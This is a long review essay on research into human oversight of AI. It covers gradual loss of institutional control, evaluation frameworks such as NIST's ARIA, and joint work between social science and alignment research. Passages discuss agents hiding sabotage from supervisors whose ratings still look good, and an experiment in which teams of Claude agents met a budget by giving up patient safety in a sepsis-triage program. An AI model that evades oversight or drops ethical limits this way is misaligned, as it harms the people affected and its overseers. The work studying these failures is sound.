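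The highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. Parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept drawing attention to the issue. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the state began paying compensation. The prime minister's party still won the election in March 2021, so pressure from voters may have mattered less than the work of journalists and members of parliament.

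Both cases count against the claim that such changes are irreversible. Agencies with automated or rigid procedures ignored people for years before other institutions forced them to change. The corrections were slow, and many families had already suffered serious financial and personal harm.

We know about these cases because someone exposed them, so they cannot show how often similar failures go uncorrected. The people who forced the changes also worked in institutions that did not depend on the benefits systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which courts, newspapers and parliaments all depend on AI at the same time. Field researchers could look for early signs of this, for instance by checking whether a court and the agency it supervises use the same supplier's system to summarise cases.

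### An erosion rate without evidence

A model with exact figures can make the future look more predictable than it is. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that concentrate on visible crises, delegate more decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gradually lose the ability to question it. The central equation is:

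next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Capacity is an institution's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions the institution makes without human deliberation, and U is 1 in years when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise.

If an institution delegates all its decisions and loses 8% of its capacity a year from delegation alone, its capacity halves in about 8.3 years. If it delegates half its decisions, halving takes about 17 years. With full delegation and disuse together, the yearly loss is 17% and capacity halves in 3.7 years. Sahoo concludes that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case.

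The number in brackets in the equation is never greater than 1, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. Sahoo reports that the point of no return appears under slow, medium and fast erosion and treats this as a sign of robustness. But any steady loss eventually crosses any threshold, so changing the speed cannot test whether the loss is reversible. A fairer test would include ways to rebuild capacity, such as hiring, training, court rulings and political reform, and determine when these fail to keep up with the erosion.

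The erosion rates are no better supported. Sahoo attributes them to earlier research, but several of the cited works concern something else:

- An 8% yearly loss of capability supposedly comes from John Donahue's *The Privatization Decision* (1989), which Sahoo describes as tracking the privatisation of British prisons. Britain's first privately managed prison did not open until 1992.
- Sahoo cites Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, for a monthly loss of 10% to 15% in people's ability to correct AI. Their experiments examined how well people learn when an AI system makes mistakes, and how this affects the performance of the team. They did not track people's skills over months.
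- A monthly loss of 10% to 20% in complex skills supposedly comes from a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Its title is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.
- For the loss of capability when staff change roles, Sahoo cites a paper on superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity.

The memory paper belongs to a debate over why people forget items they have just seen or heard. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* explains that some researchers blame the passage of time, while others, including Lewandowsky, blame interference from other mental activity. The time scale is also wrong for institutions, since Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, describe working memory as usually holding information for a few seconds.

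Sahoo also confuses monthly and yearly rates. A loss of 10% to 15% a month would compound to between 72% and 86% a year, but Sahoo uses the monthly figure to support a yearly rate of 10% to 15%.

The paper's historical test uses United States federal spending from 2007 to 2024. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion to $92 billion, and from about 86% to 52% of federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because $150 billion was less than 6% of federal spending in 2007. Even correct figures would measure budgets rather than people's ability to contest decisions. Most of the period also came before governments had advanced AI to delegate to.

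The real erosion rate could be higher or lower than 8%, or even zero, and it probably varies between institutions. Sahoo's causal explanation is still possible, but the figure of 15 to 20 years is not a sound basis for planning.

### What a long-term study would track

Sahoo's list of possible indicators is more useful than the model. It includes how often people challenge AI recommendations, how long experts stay in their jobs, whether institutions can coordinate without AI, and whether policy moves away from goals people have endorsed. It also includes the gap between human and AI decision times, but this is a poor measure because the gap grows whenever AI gets faster, even if people deliberate as well as before.

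The number of challenges is ambiguous too. It may fall because decisions have improved or because people have given up. Under Robodebt, many people simply paid. A long-term study would therefore need several measures together:

- **Influence inside the organisation.** Researchers could attend meetings and record who can object to an AI recommendation, how often anyone does, and how often this changes the decision.
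- **Errors and appeals.** An independent team could check a random sample of decisions each year. If errors stayed common while appeals fell, people would probably be losing influence.
- **Effects of a successful appeal.** Researchers could record whether the organisation corrects only that person's case or also changes the rule, and how long it takes after the first warning.
- **Dependence on people.** For a firm, this includes the work it cannot do without staff and the share of its income that comes from ordinary customers. For a state, it includes the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages.
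- **Independence of outside checks.** Researchers could record whether the courts, auditors and journalists who scrutinise the organisation have their own expertise and use different AI suppliers.
- **Ability to work without AI.** Staff could handle a sample of old cases unaided every year, including some unusual ones.

The study should start before the organisations adopt AI and include similar ones that adopt it later or not at all. Otherwise, researchers could mistake budget cuts or a change of government for an effect of AI. It would also need to run long enough for slow erosion to become measurable. An institution losing 8% of its capacity a year would lose about 22% in three years, which good measures might detect, but one losing 1% a year would take more than ten years to lose a tenth.

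If an organisation never tries to work without AI, researchers cannot tell from observation alone whether the change is reversible. Researchers could ask a few organisations to switch off an AI system in one department for a week each year, with safeguards for anyone who depends on the service. They could then record which work stops, who knows how to restart it, and whether managers are still willing to repeat the exercise the following year.

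## Evaluation frameworks with human and systemic layers

When AI developers decide whether to release a system, they rely mostly on evaluations, which are tests that they or outside assessors run to judge whether the system is safe enough. They are unlikely to base that decision on a ten-year field study of a benefits office, but field research could influence it by becoming part of the evaluations. Several groups have designed evaluation frameworks that can include such research.

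### Three layers

The framework that later work cites most often here comes from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, start from the system-safety idea that context determines whether a capability does harm. They divide evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluators examine:

- **Capability:** the AI system and its technical parts, such as its training data and filters.
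- **Human interaction:** the people who use the system, what it does to them, and how well person and system perform together.
- **Systemic impact:** the institutions, economy and natural environment in which people use it.

Weidinger and colleagues apply all three layers to misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or ask it questions that people often answer wrongly. But the share of false statements is a poor measure of risk, because hardly anyone would believe some falsehoods, such as a video of a cat scuba diving. Evaluators therefore also need to know how credible the output looks and whether it concerns something important, such as police violence shortly before an election.

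At the human interaction layer, researchers show participants true and false material and measure whether participants can tell the difference and whether their beliefs change. Researchers can test remedies in the same way. Some experiments have found that labelling only part of the false content makes people more inclined to believe unlabelled content.

At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic material circulates. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, across places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Such comparisons help separate the system's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

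Results from one layer can reverse the conclusion from another. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of its answers and users believe a fifth of the errors, so 2% of its answers mislead someone. A second model is wrong in 4% of its answers, but its users have stopped checking and believe three-quarters of the errors, so 3% of its answers mislead someone, although it would score higher on a test of accuracy.

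Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 that had been applied to a generative AI system. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of these evaluations examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

These figures are three years old and predate most of today's AI agents. The reviewers worked at an AI company and probably knew of more benchmarks than social science studies. The 9.1% for the human interaction layer includes laboratory experiments as well as field studies. People still rely on the 2023 review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that evaluators neglect the outer two layers.

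### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of evidence in one evaluation through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

Each application attempted at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, or planning a trip. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. An application that reveals the end of a series despite its instructions might also reveal private or dangerous information.

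NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, evaluators ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for the task and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators then judged 508 of the resulting dialogues, according to the full pilot report from NIST (2025). They often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. In the first, uncalibrated round, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

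NIST's *ARIA Design Document* accurately describes its field testing as a simulation of deployment contexts, so it was not a field study in the usual sense. Testers brought their own dietary needs and travel preferences and could talk to the application for as long as they liked. But their instructions were to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, and no real meal depended on the result. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which measures intention rather than behavior.

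The pilot had no systemic layer either, as no part of it examined how an application affected an organisation. Model testing and most of the red teaming covered capability, and field testing covered human interaction.

### How the ratings become a score

NIST converts the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk, and combines them in stages. These are the results for the meal planner:

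| Type of testing | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | | | 6.30 |

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the rules, which reproduce the published numbers:

1. Average the annotators' scores for each type of testing. In model testing, the meal planner scored 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for the quality of its responses, 5.33 for broken rules, and 4.24 and 5.95 on two questions about usefulness. The mean is 6.30.
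2. Do the same for the testers' answers, but use the median for field testing. The five field-testing scores were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, so the median is 2.03.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' results. For field testing, the mean of 3.56 and 2.03 is 2.80.
4. Take the highest of the three combined scores, which is 6.30.

Taking the maximum prevents good results in one kind of test from cancelling out a serious problem in another. But it hides most of the evidence about people. The field-testing score could have been anything from 0 to 6.30 without affecting the overall result. A simple average of the three scores would have been 4.16.

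Under this rule, evidence from users can raise the overall score but never lower it. The meal planner would still score 6.30 even if users reliably noticed and corrected its mistakes.

The averages in the earlier steps can also hide serious problems. In field testing, annotators gave the meal planner 2.50 for broken rules and 7.42 for superfluous information. Superfluous information therefore contributed almost three times as much to the average as broken rules, even though a broken rule could mean recommending an ingredient to someone who is allergic to it.

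The overall score also rests on very little data. The model-testing script for the meal planner had eight prompts, all from a conversation about hamburgers and hot dogs. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores came from small samples. Taking the maximum makes this problem worse, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

NIST did not intend people to rely on the overall figure alone. Its presentation *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the planned output as a tree of results rather than a single score. According to the pilot report, comparisons between the three published applications are not meaningful because each did a different task.

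The full tree is much more informative. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons the meal planner did so badly in model testing even though field testers liked it. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble what people ask for.

The annotators answered five of the same questions in both kinds of testing, and their average on those five fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.84 in field testing. Most of the gap therefore remains when experts do all the rating. This is only suggestive because the samples are so small, but it counts against the idea that the testers' inattention was the main reason for the gap.

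### What followed the pilot

In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for others to use. A month earlier, it had released a draft of a broader method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which helps organisations design assessments around their own goals. The draft has four stages and a constructed example, and NIST took comments until October. Both documents are guidance, so whether they lead to more evidence about people depends on who uses them.

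Reva Schwartz, the first author of the plan for the ARIA pilot, has since worked on two proposals outside NIST. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, a paper for a 2026 conference with proceedings dated 2027, propose an evaluation in six stages:

1. Ask people in the setting what they hope for and worry about.
2. Turn those concerns into behaviour that evaluators can observe, and choose methods.
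3. Run the tests with suitable people and tasks.
4. Analyse the results in the light of the original concerns.
5. Explain them to the people who have to make decisions.
6. Keep monitoring the system as its use changes.

Many evaluations start from whatever dataset is available. In CIRCLE, by contrast, evaluators might first learn that teachers worry about students relying too much on a chatbot, and only then decide what to measure.

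CIRCLE is so far a proposal, which Schwartz and colleagues illustrate with an imagined school. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, works out the second stage for a similar hypothetical school. In one task, a student takes a grammar quiz that an AI tool marks. The evaluators look for correct answers that the tool has marked wrong, and check whether the student objects.

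Alignment researchers could use a similar test to study human oversight. They could give a developer a coding agent whose summary contradicts its code, and record whether the developer challenges the summary. But each task in the school example lasts only 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short for a person to become complacent.

The second proposal is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes two components that FRAME is developing. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems for set tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators for decision-makers. FRAME exists as an organisation, but the white paper describes its testing system as still under construction.

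Large panels could estimate how common a shortcut is, but remote participants would be working on someone else's task, as they were in ARIA. Schwartz and Waters want evaluations to show, for example, whether employees are losing critical skills. A panel could not show that unless researchers followed its members in their own jobs for a long time.

Some harms appear only after repeated use, so a test of single answers will miss them. Weidinger and colleagues recommend interactive evaluations that follow the same people over time. In one existing line of such research, people learned the board game Go from an AI teacher, and researchers then looked for changes in their skill and style of play. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands was also interactive, but it covered a single session, so it could not show how habits develop over months at work.

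### Detecting failed oversight

Evaluations at the human interaction layer should reveal failing oversight, but only if evaluators look for it. Weidinger and colleagues mention loss of "meaningful human control" in their definition of harms to human autonomy. Their detailed list of these harms covers misuse of someone's identity, manipulation, overreliance and exploitation of people's work. Overreliance is the closest to failing oversight, but their example is a loss of skill rather than a supervisor who fails to stop a harmful agent.

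ARIA's questionnaire would work poorly for this purpose. Testers report whether the application was helpful, accurate and satisfying, and whether they trust it. An agent that successfully hid sabotage would get excellent ratings, which NIST's method would treat as a sign of low risk. The experiment with silent faults in code illustrates the problem, since most participants who missed a fault were confident in the result.

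Suppose annotators who know what an agent did rate a session 8 out of 10 for risk, while the user, who noticed nothing, rates it 0. The average is a moderate 4, which hides the 8-point gap, the important result for anyone interested in oversight. Evaluators could report the gap separately, as long as annotators and users answer the same questions.

The rule for combining layers should also depend on the threat model. For loss of control, the harm that gets through depends on the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate at which supervisors miss them. If supervisors miss 40% of attempts, an agent that attempts harm in 10% of tasks gets ten times as much harm through as one that attempts it in 1%, but the maximum of the two rates is 40% in both cases.

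NIST's approach permits a better rule, because Greenberg and colleagues allow evaluators to choose a different way of combining results at each point in the tree. For example, an evaluator could multiply the rate of sabotage attempts in a model experiment by the miss rate in a study of supervisors. The two studies would have to cover the same kind of sabotage, because people may catch a deleted database more often than a subtly altered metric.

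### Detecting lost influence

Gradual disempowerment belongs at the systemic layer. A long-term comparison of public agencies that adopt AI at different times would fit there, as the Stack Overflow study does, but it would examine agencies, while most evaluations examine a product.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state clearly which system, version, purpose and users it covers, and that its findings not be assumed to apply to others. This is good practice for judging a product, but it could miss a gradual loss of influence. The systems at a hundred agencies could each pass an evaluation while the courts, auditors and newspapers that supervise those agencies all came to depend on the same supplier.

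They also suggest publishing anonymous results pooled from many evaluations. Pooling would help if each evaluation recorded the same facts about influence, such as who can overrule the system and whether staff can work without it. Without those facts, pooled results would mostly describe how well the products performed.

In one of their examples of what an evaluator might find inside an institution, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency could not provide a credible and complete set in time, which hindered later audits. Testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed that the agency could no longer account for its own decisions.

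The systemic layer is also relevant to loss of control. Weidinger and colleagues include small systems in it, such as a single hospital, and recommend ethnographic research during pilot projects. Observing how a software company decides what its AI agents may do would also count as research at this layer.

### Who pays and who acts

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation work by who is best placed to do it. They assign capability mainly to companies that build models, human interaction mainly to companies that build applications, and systemic impact mainly to governments and other outside groups. This leaves systemic impact, the layer with the fewest evaluations, to the organisations with the least access to AI companies' data.

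According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations of advanced models usually happen because the developer has invited or paid for them. The developer then influences what evaluators test, how long they have and what they may publish. Information about how a system is used poses a different problem, because it has to come from the organisations that deploy the system, and often nobody collects it.

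They propose that independent evaluators be paid from a fund rather than directly by the company under evaluation, and that an outside authority settle disputes over access. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluators could publish a finding that there was not enough evidence to judge, so the company would gain less from secrecy. Two of the four authors, Schwartz and Waters, are also developing FRAME, so they have an interest in demand for evaluations of real use. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want support from people without that interest.

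Someone also has to act on the result. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* explains that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification, so a high score has no automatic consequences. Human evidence has had a more direct effect when the company that gathered it also controlled the product, as with Anthropic's test and the new default settings in Claude Code. But in that case Anthropic had chosen the test and the remedy.

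### Can a slow study affect a release?

Weidinger and colleagues use Collingridge's dilemma to describe the difficulty. People can change a technology's direction more easily early in its development, when they know little about its effects, than later, when they know more. The dilemma is most severe for studies of systemic impact, because much of the evidence appears only after many people have adopted the system.

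A study of how people use a new model can rarely finish before release, but it can influence later decisions. A company can release the model to a few organisations first, widen agents' permissions in steps, or change the default settings. Software is easier to change after release than a bridge or a drug, although customers who have reorganised their work around an agent may resist losing it.

Researchers can also study supervisors before the model they will supervise exists. If researchers have measured how often experienced developers notice a misleading summary, a company can use that figure when it assesses its next agent. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly advise evaluators to review a finding whenever the model changes. If people's habits change more slowly than models do, a small follow-up test could check whether the old figure still holds, without repeating the whole study.

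Developers also use models internally, sometimes before releasing them. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators with "employee-like" access. If the terms allowed it, those evaluators could watch how staff supervise agents in their ordinary work and report before the public release. AI company staff know far more about agents than most customers do, so their mistakes would suggest that customers have similar problems, but their success would be only weak evidence that customers supervise agents well.

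### Company frameworks and the law

Company safety frameworks have mostly relied on evidence about models. In 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind required stronger safeguards when a model reached specified capability thresholds. Companies can use uplift studies to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but these studies do not measure whether people can supervise the model.

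The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, also from 2025, requires a wider range of evidence. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories with the most advanced models must assess several risks, including loss of control. They must evaluate the model, gather information from sources other than testing, and monitor the model after release. The suggested sources include interviews and surveys, but signatories can choose others. A field study would therefore count as relevant evidence but would not be compulsory.

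American states differ on whether AI developers must undergo independent assessment. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires large developers of advanced models to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The law focuses on models and catastrophic risks. California will designate independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot in which up to five such organisations will assess whole AI systems against the state's risk standards.

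Kalkar and colleagues criticise the emphasis on models and want evaluators to spend more effort on everyday harms in the places where people use AI. They tend to associate models with catastrophic risks and deployment with everyday ones. Oversight failures don't fit this division, because they happen in ordinary workplaces and could contribute to a catastrophe. An auditor in Illinois who examined only the model would miss them, and an evaluator who studied the workplace but asked only about productivity, accessibility and customer complaints might miss them too.

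## Joint work between field researchers and alignment researchers

Even when an evaluation framework includes evidence about people, someone has to gather that evidence for others to use. Since 2019, several groups have tried to bring social scientists and alignment researchers together. Some wanted alignment teams to hire social scientists. Others challenged the definition of AI safety, proposed problems for both sides to study, or set up shared conferences and grants. The clearest case of research on organisations informing an alignment experiment came about differently, when researchers tested an old idea about human groups on teams of AI agents.

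### Hiring social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, called for social scientists to join alignment research. They expected developers to teach AI systems what people value largely by asking people questions, and people often answer badly because of bias, ignorance or lack of time. Someone therefore has to study the people answering, because better machine learning cannot solve that problem.

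Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed way for a person to supervise a system that knows more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the systems for winning. The hope is that honesty wins because an opponent can expose a lie, but this depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of quality to reason beyond their own ability, but that below it, debate would reward arguments that exploit the judge's biases.

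AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all three parts. In a version they had tried, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew on the photograph and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could also catch the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because people find it hard to lie that fast, which might not be true of an AI system.

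They also ran a debate on a question from theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater did not notice, and the dishonest debater won. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Small qualitative studies are good at revealing design faults like this one, which became clear from watching a single session.

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to design such experiments properly. They listed seven questions, such as whether training or teamwork improves people's judgement, and whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in another. All seven are about a person whose only task is to judge. The disciplines they named include experimental psychology, economics and law, but not sociology or anthropology, where much fieldwork takes place. They listed realistic tasks last among the features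 they wanted in an experiment, and qualified the item with "ideally".

When OpenAI published the paper, Irving and Askell said that the company was hiring full-time social scientists and that they met regularly with outside ones. Irving later became chief scientist at UK AISI, whose cognitive science agenda also calls for controlled experiments on human judgement, so the work is still focused on the laboratory. AI systems can now argue in ordinary language, so people no longer need to stand in for the debaters, but the questions about judges remain.

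### Contesting the agenda

Irving and Askell accepted alignment researchers' account of the problem and asked social scientists to help solve it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson disputed that account in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. When they wrote, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models, and large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

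In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a talk there in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT showed how an argument from technical safety could support a demand from the second group.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when a system optimises only some of the things a person cares about. Suppose a news app can measure how long people read but not how well informed they are. If it pursues reading time hard enough, it will give up more and more accuracy for small gains in reading time, and its readers may end up worse off than without it. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the unmeasured quantity could also be other people's interests. A system that ignores a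 group might then harm that group, not just fail to help it. Some participants replied that the result assumes the measured and unmeasured quantities are independent, which may not hold in real systems.

Two AI companies described asking members of the public to write rules for a model. Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States, and their rules differed in important ways from rules that developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Participants questioned whether a company should run a democratic process about its own product, and noticed that community advocacy groups were missing.

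Anthropic's project used public input to train a model, a step most field findings don't reach. But both companies collected opinions about what a model should do, without observing how people used one. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford reported at the same meeting that no developer in his transparency index disclosed how its flagship model affected users.

Some critics objected to any widening of the meaning of AI safety. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that it confuses threats to civilisation with complaints about who appears in generated pictures. Chen (2023), policy director at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, was uneasy for a different reason. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* responded to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI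 safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen observed that the speech tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI".

If discrimination is treated as a safety problem, organisations that already work on safety may decide how to study it and who gets funding. Researchers who have spent years with affected communities could be reduced to supplying examples for someone else's research programme.

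Lazar and Nelson's argument has had a more visible influence on research agendas than on experiments. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites their article and proposes topics where the two communities' aims overlap. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison of the fields, partly because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other safety research.

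### Sharing problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways to bridge AI safety and AI ethics: connecting the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, and working on the same problems. They recommend only the last, which they call the critical bridging of problems, and doubt that the others are always feasible or desirable. Critical bridging could involve joint red-teaming, evaluations that both sides design, or workshops where opponents argue out a disagreement.

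In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) is more hopeful about the two communities. He argues that their apparent competition for attention and money rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that they should unite against "accelerationists". Such an alliance might succeed politically without its members reading one another's studies.

Besides better evidence for evaluations, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, some methods that reduce toxic language also bias a model against marginalised groups. Field researchers could look for similar conflicts in workplaces, which tests of each safeguard on its own could miss. A security team that makes an agent ask permission more often may leave developers with so many requests that they stop reading them.

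Another of their topics is whether many AI systems are safe together when each is safe alone. Only six of the papers that engaged with the other field touched on this, although field researchers have long studied how groups of competent people produce bad results.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that joint work has drawbacks. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken. Some people might also mention the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own methods, much like the "human-washing" that worries Bo and colleagues. And confrontation can be productive when it exposes whose evidence counts.

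Independence also makes agreement between teams more convincing, such as when an interview study and a model experiment both suggest that reviewers miss misleading summaries. Two teams can study the same failure and still work independently and publish separately. The proposal is too recent for anyone to credit it with new joint studies.

### Shared conferences and grants

Unlike the main AI ethics conferences, the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) attracts a substantial number of technical safety researchers. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants for *Studying People to Study AI* there. They found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others did.

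UK AISI has gone further by paying for research. It announced its grants for systemic AI safety at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* justifies the programme on the grounds that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. According to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 300 applications led to 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. The grants therefore totalled at most £4 million, while a single project in the institute's separate alignment fund could receive £1 million.

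Several of the projects are close to field research. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads one on how workplaces can counter systemic risks, and Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham leads another on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The programme also covers how automation affects operators' skills, which is relevant to gradual disempowerment. Other projects are technical, such as studies of how AI agents behave in games.

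The University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector* introduces a project on how local authorities turn ethical ideas into safe uses of AI. At a conference on similar questions, described in the university's *AI on the Frontline*, people from local government talked about the difficulties they had met. There appears to be no public overview of the 20 projects' findings, so it is hard to tell whether any have reached alignment researchers.

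The programme's rules did little to help joint work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* says that work on models was out of scope. For example, applicants could propose ways to build trust in legitimate news, but not ways to make a model more factual. The institute wanted projects about the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

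These limits were reasonable because they protected a small programme from the much larger field of model research. But they also meant one institute funded systemic research and alignment research separately, with no obvious money for connecting the two. The division was not complete, since one group of grants aimed to help AI systems make "more aligned choices". A small additional grant could let a workplace project and an alignment project investigate the same failure.

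### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Alignment researchers usually test one agent at a time, while companies increasingly run several together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Transcripts suggested that agents given a narrow part of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole job, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

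Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. They took their main hypothesis, diffusion of responsibility, from social science. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané reported that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others had noticed it too. Srinivasan and colleagues also drew on Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster and on economists' work on why organisations fail. Darley and Latané staged their emergencies in a laboratory, so the idea comes only partly from research on real organisations.

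To test it on AI, Srinivasan and colleagues needed a task that a team could do badly even if each member did its own part well. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

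The agents could not both reach the 95% target for treating sepsis cases and keep to the budget. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Even with no false alarms, that costs an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

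Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the basic team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

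A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. These three records turned diffusion of responsibility into something measurable. If it caused the gap, teams and single agents should do about equally well once the analysis accounts for these behaviours. This table shows estimates across all five models:

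| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Difference left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

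The three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between the single agent and the basic team. More than half of the difference is explained only when the analysis adds attempts to fix the program, which suggests that noticing a problem was often not enough. The split between noticing and fixing is rough, because an agent can hardly fix a harm that nobody has noticed.

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The document set out safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious in its own part, which would explain why the combination worked best.

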